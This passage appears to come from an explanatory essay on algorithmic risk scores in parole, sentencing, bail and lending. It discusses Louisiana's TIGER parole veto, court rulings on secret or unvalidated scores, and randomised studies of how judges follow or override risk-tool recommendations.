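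Suppose 20 percent of people who get the usual letter qualify for a loan within two years. The lender would need about 6,500 people in each group to detect a rise to 22 percent. A lender that refuses 100,000 applicants a year could recruit both groups in about seven weeks.

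## Giving a prisoner the reasons and a way to contest them

An American bank has to tell a refused borrower its main reasons. A state often has to tell a refused prisoner less, although the prisoner has far more to lose. In Louisiana, a 2024 law lets prisoners appear before the parole board only if their computerised risk score is low. Reed met the board before a score blocked release, but a Louisiana prisoner with a moderate score can't appear before it at all. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out parole automatically for large parts of its prison population.

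### A rehabilitation tool that became a veto

The score comes from a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke developed it at Louisiana State University with the state's corrections department, using a $1.75 million federal grant. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that TIGER draws on 15 years of data about what happened to more than 100,000 people after they left prison. Nordyke told ProPublica that the aim was to give the riskiest prisoners the most addiction counselling, therapy and job training, so that fewer of them would return to prison.

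The model may be simple. In 2021 LSU was developing newer versions, with separate formulas for men and women and for drug, property and violent crimes. LSU mentions logistic regression, the method behind most points tables, in describing them. If the version that now controls parole is similar, the state could print the whole formula on a page or two. But Calvin Alexander, a prisoner whose hearing was cancelled because of his score, told ProPublica that he and others had "no idea of how they come up with these scores".

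LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, compared with 62 percent for an older tool that asked 13 questions. It also reports that about 42 percent of people released in Louisiana returned to prison within five years, so a rule that called everybody safe would have been right 58 percent of the time. If accuracy here means the share of correct labels, TIGER would mislabel 200 of every 1,000 people at 80 percent accuracy. If half of those mistakes were false positives, 100 of the 580 people who would have stayed out of prison would get a bad rating, or about one in six. LSU doesn't report how many of the mistakes are false positives, and the share could be higher under the 2024 law, which treats a moderate rating as a refusal.

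False positives mattered less when the score only guided services, because they meant that someone got counselling they didn't need. Even that could do some harm. A Louisiana corrections official told LSU that too much supervision can take low-risk people away from their jobs and make them riskier. Under the new law, a false positive can keep someone in prison for years longer, so a cut-off that made sense for allocating course places may be a very bad one for deciding who stays in prison.

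Before 2024, the score could also help prisoners. The board began to consult TIGER in 2018, and LSU's law students cited low scores when they argued for their clients' release. One man left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low score. Three former board members told ProPublica they did not object to TIGER as one factor among many. Since 2024, a moderate or high score has barred a prisoner from a parole hearing, and a low score has only made a hearing possible. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, have moderate or high ratings, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway.

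### Two men with the same rating

According to ProPublica, the factors TIGER counts include the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. TIGER leaves out everything people do in prison to rehabilitate themselves. Alexander and another man, Alonzo Allen, had similar criminal histories and the same moderate rating, but the board considered Allen's case before the law changed.

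| | Alonzo Allen | Calvin Alexander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | 40 years, for drug offences and carrying a gun | 20 years, for drug offences |
| Earlier parole | Revoked twice | Violated by drinking and breaking curfew |
| Record in prison | Classes and work on his addictions; written up for contraband, including $2 worth of sugar | Anger management, a trade and drug treatment; no disciplinary problems as his hearing approached |
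| Outcome | Paroled in 2021 | Hearing cancelled in 2024 |

At Allen's hearing, the prison warden said Allen had kept taking classes after they could no longer earn him time off his sentence. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong and whether Allen could prove it. Allen said he could, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica interviewed him nearly four years later, he was sober, drove a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

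One success doesn't show that the board predicts better than TIGER. If 40 of every 100 people with a moderate rating reoffend, 60 don't, and reporters are more likely to write about one of those 60. Allen was also lucky in his panel, since some members already refused everyone with a moderate or high rating. But the hearing let him give the board evidence that the formula had never used, and he didn't need to understand the formula to do that.

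Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when the state cancelled his hearing. None of the factors ProPublica lists would reflect this. He had left school in the fourth grade to help support his family and began selling crack cocaine as a child, so he probably had little lawful work to report. The economist Megan Stevenson objects that a score based on past employment implies that poor people should have less chance of parole than rich people. Past employment may well help predict reoffending, but a parole board could at least ask why a prisoner had worked so little.

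### How much of the fall in parole comes from the score

Louisiana's board freed 858 prisoners in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, according to an analysis by ProPublica and Verite News. The score may not explain the whole 78 percent drop, because the state also changed several other things. Prisoners now need a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The board's vote must now be unanimous, whereas a majority was sometimes enough before. Landry also appointed five of the board's seven members.

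The number of hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48 percent to 26 percent. Shapley values can divide the drop between these two causes, just as they divide a prediction between two facts:

| Order of the changes | Paroles lost through fewer hearings | Paroles lost through fewer approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearings fall first | 515 | 158 |
| Approvals fall first | 278 | 395 |
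| Average | 396 | 277 |

The score can't easily explain the second column of losses. If anything, it should have raised the approval rate, because it keeps out the people the board was most likely to refuse.

Risk scores also account for only part of the fall in hearings shown in the first column. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August 1 and December 13, 2024, or about 16 a month. At that pace it would have cancelled about 270 by the end of 2025, a quarter of the fall. The true effect could be much larger, because prisoners who know that their score bars them have no reason to apply. The law also requires a longer clean record, which would have kept some people from getting a hearing.

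The unanimity rule can greatly reduce the number of paroles granted. Suppose each of three members votes for parole in 70 percent of cases, independently of the others. A majority would approve 78 percent of cases, but all three would vote for parole in only 34 percent. Real members judge the same evidence and often agree, so the effect is smaller. But a panel that must be unanimous can't approve a larger share of its cases than its strictest member does, and two of Landry's appointees voted for parole only about 21 percent of the time.

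The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* argues that the new laws aren't the only cause of the drop in paroles. People convicted of violent crimes made up about 43 percent of the state's prisoners in 2012 and more than 55 percent in 2025, so the board hears harder cases. A 2017 reform had also made many nonviolent prisoners eligible, and most of them have since left. Both points are fair, but these changes were gradual, and the drop from 32 paroles a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect is too sudden for them to explain.

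The law's supporters have also given reasons for using the score. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications took the board's time away from the most deserving prisoners. But the board was already hearing 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Landry said that early release insulted victims and sent unreformed criminals back to their neighbourhoods. According to state figures, 22 percent of parolees returned to custody within five years, compared with 40 percent of people who served their full terms. Parole may not have caused that difference, because the board tried to choose safer people, but the figures are hardly evidence that it was choosing badly.

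The board's director adds that the reforms reflect the will of Louisiana's citizens. Elected legislators openly chose this rule, which makes it more democratic than a tool that a court buys without public debate. But Alexander can't learn from their vote which facts produced his rating, or whether those facts were true.

Most people barred by the score will eventually leave prison. In 2025 the board began reviewing those due for automatic release through good-time credits, to see whether specific conditions of supervision would help them. This review is much closer to TIGER's original purpose. The board's published goals for the 2026 legislative session did not include changing the score rule.

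Keeping Alexander in prison for five more years would cost the state roughly $185,000, compared with $11,000 for parole supervision, based on ProPublica's estimates of about $37,000 a year per prisoner and $2,200 per parolee. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. The governor's office dismisses such warnings, and the forecast may prove too high, since the prison population grew by only about 1,700 in Landry's first two years.

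### Secret and untested scores in court

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned a prison sentence. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The judge read a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis high risk, referred to the rating in court, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

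Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy while the company kept the formula secret. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could see the answers and records used for the score and point out any that were false, even though he couldn't see how the formula weighed them.

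Under the court's conditions, judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must have other reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. The warnings are honest, but a judge who reads that a score may be too high for black defendants can do little to correct for it without knowing by how much.

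The court tolerated the secrecy largely because the score was not supposed to decide the outcome by itself. Louisiana's law removes that safeguard. *Loomis* doesn't bind Louisiana courts, and it concerned sentencing, so it wouldn't win Alexander a hearing. But it gives little support to a state that wants an unexplained score to decide the outcome.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court considered a different weakness. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known about this concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

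The court held that this broke a Canadian statute, which requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. It didn't find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. It granted him a declaration but didn't order his release. Even so, the ruling helps prisoners because it makes the institution that relies on a score responsible for checking it for bias. A prisoner can't run a validation study, so if he had to prove bias before anyone checked for it, probably nobody would check.

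A similar duty in Louisiana would require the state to test TIGER separately for black prisoners, who make up nearly two-thirds of its prison population. There is good reason to test for this, because black Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white Americans but have more drug convictions. The state didn't answer ProPublica's questions about racial bias in its use of the scores.

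### The limited right to a hearing

In *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that prisoners have no constitutional right to release before a valid sentence ends. A state can create a protected expectation of parole through the wording of its law. Nebraska had done so by requiring its parole board to release eligible prisoners unless certain reasons applied. Even then, the state owes prisoners only a chance to be heard and a statement of the reasons for refusal.

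In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), two California prisoners challenged their parole denials. They had spoken at their hearings, seen their records in advance and received reasons. Lower courts sided with them because the evidence that they were dangerous looked weak, but the Supreme Court said federal judges should check only whether the prisoners got the required procedure. A parole board could therefore give a poor reason and still satisfy the federal Constitution.

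Louisiana may not owe its prisoners even that much, because its Supreme Court held in 1993 that the state's parole laws create no protected expectation of release. A state can reduce what it owes prisoners by promising them less, which seems backwards when the decision affects them just as much.

People already on parole have much stronger rights. Before a state sends them back to prison, it must give them a fair hearing and let them present evidence and witnesses, as the ACLU of Arkansas' *Fason v. Hamlet* (2026) explains. That lawsuit accuses Arkansas of routinely denying parolees these protections, and the ACLU of Arkansas reports that it is proceeding as a class action. A letter was enough in Alexander's case because Louisiana never paroled him. If it had paroled him and later accused him of drinking, he could have called witnesses.

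Alexander's better argument may be that the law was passed after his crime. The Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed, and the law professor Sonja Starr told ProPublica that Louisiana appears to have done this, since the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. A prisoner who makes this claim has to show that the new rule creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The best evidence would be the parole board's records. If the board used to parole, say, 30 percent of applicants with moderate scores, the law cut their chances to zero.

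The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana has ruled on a comparable change in Texas. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes the case of Richard Kyles, who went to prison for life in 1975, when a simple majority of a small panel could parole him. Texas later required two-thirds of the whole board. The court held that applying this rule to Kyles might be unconstitutional, though it rejected another Texas prisoner's challenge in 2008. The case against TIGER is stronger than the case against a voting rule, because a prisoner may still persuade a larger board but can't change a TIGER score by argument. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided this question for TIGER.

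### A federal score that counts conduct in prison

Federal prisoners can improve their scores on PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Congress ordered the tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Justice Department released the first version a year later. PATTERN is a points table with separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. It counts age and criminal history, but also recent rule violations, completed programmes and drug treatment. Staff reassess prisoners regularly.

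PATTERN affects how federal prisoners earn and use time credits. It doesn't decide parole, which Congress abolished for federal crimes committed since November 1987. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes, and 15 days once they have kept a minimum or low risk rating over two assessments. A year of participation earns about 120 or 180 days. People with a minimum or low rating can use the credits to move sooner to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Others can ask the warden for an exception, although some crimes disqualify people completely.

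A prisoner can check the sum because the department publishes the points, but National Public Radio reported in 2022 that errors had still put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category. The department's review had also found that the general version overestimated reoffending by black and Hispanic prisoners relative to white ones.

Including good conduct in a risk score helps prisoners only if it can lower their scores enough to change their risk category. Suppose a score of 40 or less means low risk, and good conduct can take off up to 10 points. A prisoner with 48 points from the past can get down to 38, but one with 55 can get no lower than 45. If most prisoners are in the second position, the state has added factors they can change without giving many of them a way to reach low risk.

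If the score is meant to forecast reoffending, completing a course should lower it only if completion predicts less reoffending. But a legislature can reward effort without distorting the forecast. It could leave TIGER as it is and give a hearing to anyone who completes an agreed programme and keeps a clean record, whatever their score.

### What the British and Michigan systems decide

England and Wales changed their release rules on October 1, 2026. According to the Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?*, most people serving standard fixed sentences now leave automatically after a third of the term, instead of 40 or 50 percent, so someone with a six-year sentence serves two years in prison. A second group leaves after half instead of two-thirds. An independent adjudicator can add days for serious misconduct. A computer does not pick who leaves, though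 the headline of The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) could give that impression.

Exclusions from the sentencing changes depend on the offence rather than on a prediction. In August, for instance, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that people serving time for unlawful killing would keep their old release dates. The Parole Board still controls the release of people whom a court has found dangerous.

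The UK government's *Prisons and probation* describes AI software that extracts key facts from emailed court warrants and links records that belong to the same person. A separate digital service calculates release dates. The government has good reason to want this help, because prisons in England and Wales released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before. Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMP WANDSWORTH TO TRIAL AI TO STOP EARLY RELEASE ERRORS* (2025) notes that inexperienced staff were doing much of the work by hand.

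Software that links two people's records by mistake could still keep someone in prison too long. But a prisoner can contest a wrong date fairly easily, since anyone can work out a third of a six-year sentence. Nobody can show in the same way that a prediction about the next five years is wrong. Other British tools do make predictions, including one the UK government has described that uses facts such as age and past violence in custody to help officers decide when to step in or move a prisoner. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know when AI affects them, and that gaps in the law leave some without redress. It heard evidence about the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

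Michigan's new system helps set men's security levels and doesn't decide release either. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state planned to begin a trial of the tool, which comes from the nonprofit Recidiviz, in selected men's prisons on December 1. The state calls the tool "evidence-based" but hasn't itself described it as AI. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately but haven't explained what that means. If the old system picked out 10 of every 100 men who went on to commit violence, a 30 percent improvement might mean picking out 13.

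The security level could affect release indirectly, because men at lower levels have better access to vocational training and higher education, which a parole board may later want to see. A man whose level is too high because of a false entry could lose his place on a course and, later, some of his chance of parole. Michigan hasn't said publicly which facts the tool uses or whether staff can override it. TIGER's history also suggests that a state should write down what a score may be used for, because a later legislature may find another use for it.

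### What a contestable score would need

Suppose Reed's state replaces its random forest with a points table that counts 10 points or fewer as low risk. Before the hearing, Reed receives this page:

| Recorded fact | Points | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First arrest at 17 | 3 | Only a correction |
| Two earlier convictions | 4 | Only a correction |
| Parole revoked in 2009 | 3 | Only a correction |
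| No rule violations in three years | 0 | A new violation would add points |
| One course completed | 2 | A second course would reduce this to 0 |
| Total | 12 | |

If the 2009 revocation belongs to somebody else, Reed's score drops to 9. If it is Reed's, a second course would lower the score to 10. Either change would lift the veto, and Reed can see both without knowing any statistics. The page should also give the share of people with 12 points who reoffended, with separate figures for different groups where there are enough cases, since Reed can't produce those.

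Reed needs more than a form for reporting mistakes. A prisoner can't easily get a 2009 record from a courthouse, while the state can usually get it within days, so it would be reasonable to make the state prove a disputed entry or stop counting it. Prison records can be poor. WBRZ's *Lawsuit accuses Louisiana prison system of delaying inmates' release* (2026) reports on a suit filed after a state audit found that officials lacked an adequate way to determine release dates. One plaintiff says the state held her for about 100 days past her release date. A prison system that has trouble with release dates may also have trouble with the entries behind a risk score.

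Some prisoners also need someone to explain the page to them. Alexander can't read or write, so a fellow prisoner had to read him ProPublica's questions and write down his answers. Lawyers rarely appear at Louisiana's parole hearings.

A factor counts as changeable only if prisoners have a real opportunity to change it. In Britain, where the government first described its scheme as "earned" release, the Institute for Government argues that making prisoners earn their release would be unfair because they have so little access to work and education. If Reed's prison has a two-year waiting list for the second course, the two points reflect the wait for a place. The state could offer Reed a place before the hearing, or leave the points out until it has offered one.

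Accurate data and a second course still won't help a prisoner whose score is high because of a long criminal record and who has changed in ways the score doesn't measure. For that person, a hearing is the only remedy, as it was for Allen. The prisoner should be able to call a witness such as the warden, and the board should give written reasons that respond to what it heard. Louisiana's board could probably hear some 500 more prisoners a year without exceeding its earlier workload, since it held about 890 hearings a year before Landry took office and about 360 a year afterwards.

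## Deciding what a human reviewer can change

A hearing helps a prisoner only if the people who hold it can depart from the score. Most institutions that use risk scores promise this by leaving the final decision to a judge, board member or loan officer. This protects people only if the reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes, but they may instead follow its recommendations without thinking or ignore them.

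Who is responsible for a decision depends on how the reviewer uses the score. A reviewer who corrects a score has a reason for the decision and can answer for it. If a reviewer approves every recommendation, the people who built the model and chose the threshold are making the decisions, even though the reviewer signs them. A reviewer who ignores the score is clearly responsible, but the institution can't defend those decisions by pointing to the score's accuracy.

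### How much a recommendation changes

Judges who usually agree with an algorithm may be deferring to it or reaching the same conclusions independently. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, helps distinguish the two. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who hold the first hearing after an arrest received the Public Safety Assessment in about half their cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that staff numbered the cases in order of arrival, which made the assignment of scores essentially random. Commissioners could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

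The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the trial's cases. They worked out the tool's recommendation for every case, including those in which the commissioner never saw it. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

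| | Score withheld | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recommends signature bond, commissioner agrees | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommends signature bond, commissioner sets cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool recommends cash bail, commissioner agrees | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommends cash bail, commissioner gives signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Agreement | 70% | 76% |

The commissioners agreed with the tool 70 percent of the time without seeing its recommendations, and seeing them raised agreement by only about six percentage points, to roughly three cases in four. The right-hand column alone could therefore make the tool seem more influential than it was. The commissioners set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the recommendations mostly changed who got it.

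These changes did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. In the final results, reported by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, 45 percent of people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, and 58 percent did when the commissioner didn't. Yet across all defendants, 28 percent went on to new criminal activity when the commissioner saw the score and 27 percent when the commissioner didn't. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

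Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool seems to have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high risk scores for missing court did so only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail also seems to have changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would stay out of trouble with cash bail but not without it. If that is right, even a reviewer who used the score perfectly could have prevented very little crime by setting bail.

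In Utah the same tool pushed judges towards leniency. Imai and colleagues report a trial with 9,855 first arrests. When the tool recommended release, judges still set cash bail about 80 percent of the time if they hadn't seen the score and 72 percent of the time if they had. Those decisions made up 52.7 percent and 46.1 percent of each group's total cases, respectively.

The judges may have noticed something that the tool missed. Among people the tool recommended releasing, police rearrested 14 percent of those given cash bail by judges who had not seen the score, compared with 9.8 percent of those the same judges released. But cash bail could have caused some of the difference, for example by making people lose their jobs. The case for showing judges the score also gets stronger the more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail.

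### When judges overrule the score

A low rate of overrides may be fine, since most overrides may be mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a locally developed risk score with a recommendation to release or detain. They jailed 12 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

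A judge may depart from the tool only because the judge prefers to release more people. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, they compare that group with the 830 defendants who have the lowest scores. But the judge jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

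The researchers filled the gap in these steps:

1. Take everyone below a certain score. Cases reach judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of these people.
2. Plot each judge's release rate for the group against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested.
3. Extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates how the whole group would behave if a court released all of them.
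4. Repeat the calculation for other scores, to cover every judge's release rate.

On average, 15.9 percent of the people the judges released missed court or were arrested. At the same release rates, the tool would have lowered this by 2.4 percentage points. Out of 830 people released, about 112 would have missed court or been arrested, instead of 132. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The 69 percent figure is quite uncertain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

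By the same method, if the judges had released everybody, 14.7 percent would have missed court or been arrested, a lower rate than among the people they chose to release. Out of 1,000 defendants, 170 more would have gone home, and 147 instead of 132 would have missed court or been arrested. The estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so it is safer to conclude that the judges' choices achieved little than that they did harm.

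### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the tool, apparently not by luck. Angelova and colleagues found that a judge's results in the first half of the cases predicted the results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and used the facts in the score in almost the same way. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

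The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the score left out. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

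The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such drop. Across all judges, the drop was about 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

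Different priorities, such as preventing violence, do not seem to explain the weaker judges' results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

### Why the bail studies seem to conflict

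Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating decisions would have reduced misconduct, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone did worse than the commissioners. The results conflict partly because the teams made the comparison differently. Angelova's team matched the tool's release rate to each judge's. Ben-Michael's team tested the algorithm's recommendations without adjustment, and these called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the commissioners set it in about 25 percent.

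An imaginary example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend:

| | Cash bail | Set unnecessarily | Reoffenders who avoid it | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 360 | 225 | 115 | 340 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The tool ranks people better than the judge does, but it makes more mistakes because its threshold is too harsh. A court using this tool should adjust the threshold before concluding that the judge is better.

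Whether Dane County's commissioners made better decisions than the tool also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the commissioners clearly better overall only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing one person who reoffends. At lower ratios, the comparison did not clearly favour either the commissioners or the tool.

A different threshold probably wouldn't explain everything, because the two places also used different tools. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from its own cases and updated it several times, and it performed almost as well there as a machine-learning model. Dane County used a national points table that seems to have done a poor job of ranking its residents.

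The judges' work differed too. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. The Wisconsin commissioners decided at a hearing where lawyers for both sides could take part, so the commissioners may have had more useful information to add.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Angelova's team counted missed court dates as well as arrests, while Ben-Michael's main results concern only new criminal activity. Each method also has a weakness. Angelova's team relied on extending a line to a release rate that few judges reached. The Wisconsin trial randomised access to the score, but the tool never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well it would have done.

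The two results can therefore both be true. A court has good reason to limit overrides of a tool that has been well tested locally, but if the tool was imported, the court should check that it works locally before limiting overrides.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

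The recommendation gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet decisions without money bail became about 50 percent more common for them. This suggests that judges did not use the tool only as a source of information. Some of the increase may have come from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk level, though Albright estimates that they had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases.

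After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to set no money bail in marginal cases. If they had previously set none for 40 of every 100 such people, they would now set none for 52 to 56. The increase also appeared among people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation, though judges may also have read the recommendation as a sign of what the state expected of them.

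A risk score that shields judges from blame could improve their decisions. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended. Judges who fear those consequences will jail too many harmless people, and a low score might give them the confidence to release more of them. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover.

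But a harsh recommendation also protects the reviewer from blame. A parole board that refuses to release a prisoner because of a high risk rating can cite that rating, while the people who designed it have never met the prisoner. Unless the state names someone who must answer for the recommendation, the board and the designers can blame each other.

### When judges want something else

Virginia also introduced a risk tool for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, to divert low-risk people from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the threshold, who had almost the same risk. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the recommendation affected sentencing, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended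 it.

Overall, about as many people went to jail or prison as before. Judges punished people with low scores less and people with high scores more, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the tool less over time.

One reason is that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. Introducing the tool raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people's. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac add that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences.

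Many people believe that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a sentencing judge may take that into account. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count much of this leniency as error. A state that wants judges to override the algorithm because a defendant is young should put that rule in writing. Otherwise a young defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

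### Reviewing a refused loan

Evidence on overrides in consumer lending is much scarcer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that small-business loan officers were most useful when they gathered information that the AI lacked. In hiring, research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. Both findings suggest that a lender shouldn't expect much from having a reviewer reread the same file.

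European and British law give some refused borrowers a right to human review, and Colorado law soon will. What the review can change depends on what the reviewer learns. If Ellis proves that the bank recorded the wrong card limit, a clerk can correct it and run the model again. If Ellis brings a lease showing that a flatmate will pay half the rent, the reviewer has to judge how much this lowers the risk. If Ellis brings nothing new, the reviewer can only repeat the model's decision or replace it with a guess.

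Suppose the bank earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, and that 20 percent of the applicants it refuses would default. If a reviewer approves 40 of them on instinct and picks no better than chance, 8 will default and the bank will lose 4,000. If another reviewer approves 40 applicants, all with documents showing that their real risk of default is 5 percent, 2 will default and the bank will earn 2,000.

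The bank can check this fairly easily because it sees whether each borrower approved on review repays, but it can't see whether the applicants the reviewer refused again would have repaid. So a reviewer who approves almost nobody may have an excellent record and still be useless to people like Ellis.

Another drawback of review on request is that confident people with free time are the most likely to ask for it. A bank could instead have a person review every application just above the threshold. That would reach applicants who never complain, including Ellis at 13 percent, but it would cost more, and the money would be wasted if the reviewers didn't contact the applicants or check anything outside the file.

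### Designing the review

A court can measure how much a score influences a judge by recording the judge's view before showing the score, as Logg's team did in the experiment on guessing a man's weight. If the score comes first, nobody, perhaps not even the judge, can tell whether the judge agreed with it or deferred to it. But judges may cling to a view they have already recorded, so the score would correct fewer of their mistakes. None of the bail trials compared the two orders, but a court could do so by randomly assigning cases to each.

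The timing of the hearing also matters. A judge who decides before a five-minute hearing has little besides the accompanying report to check the score against. If the court wants the judge to add anything, the defendant should speak before the decision.

Many institutions might ask reviewers to give reasons only when they override the score. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easiest choice for a tired official, who can follow a harsh recommendation without explaining why. A better rule would require a reason for every decision to detain someone or refuse parole, whatever the score. The reason should refer to a fact about the person, because "high risk score" would only repeat the recommendation.

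The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest limiting overrides to information that the model lacks and that plausibly affects risk. A judge could then override the model because a defendant has a place in a treatment programme, but not because a telephone number is missing. Someone also has to look for favourable facts. Pretrial officers in that city recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to detain the defendant. A parole board that received only such warnings would never learn about Reed's stroke, though Reed's board couldn't override the score even if it knew.

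If one kind of fact repeatedly leads to good overrides, the state can add it to the model. Angelova and colleagues recommend this, along with regular feedback to judges about the people they released.

Courts also need to check how judges use overrides. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advises officials to clarify their override procedures and monitor their effects. Overrides can increase racial inequality. In the Virginia courts where the risk tool had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores.

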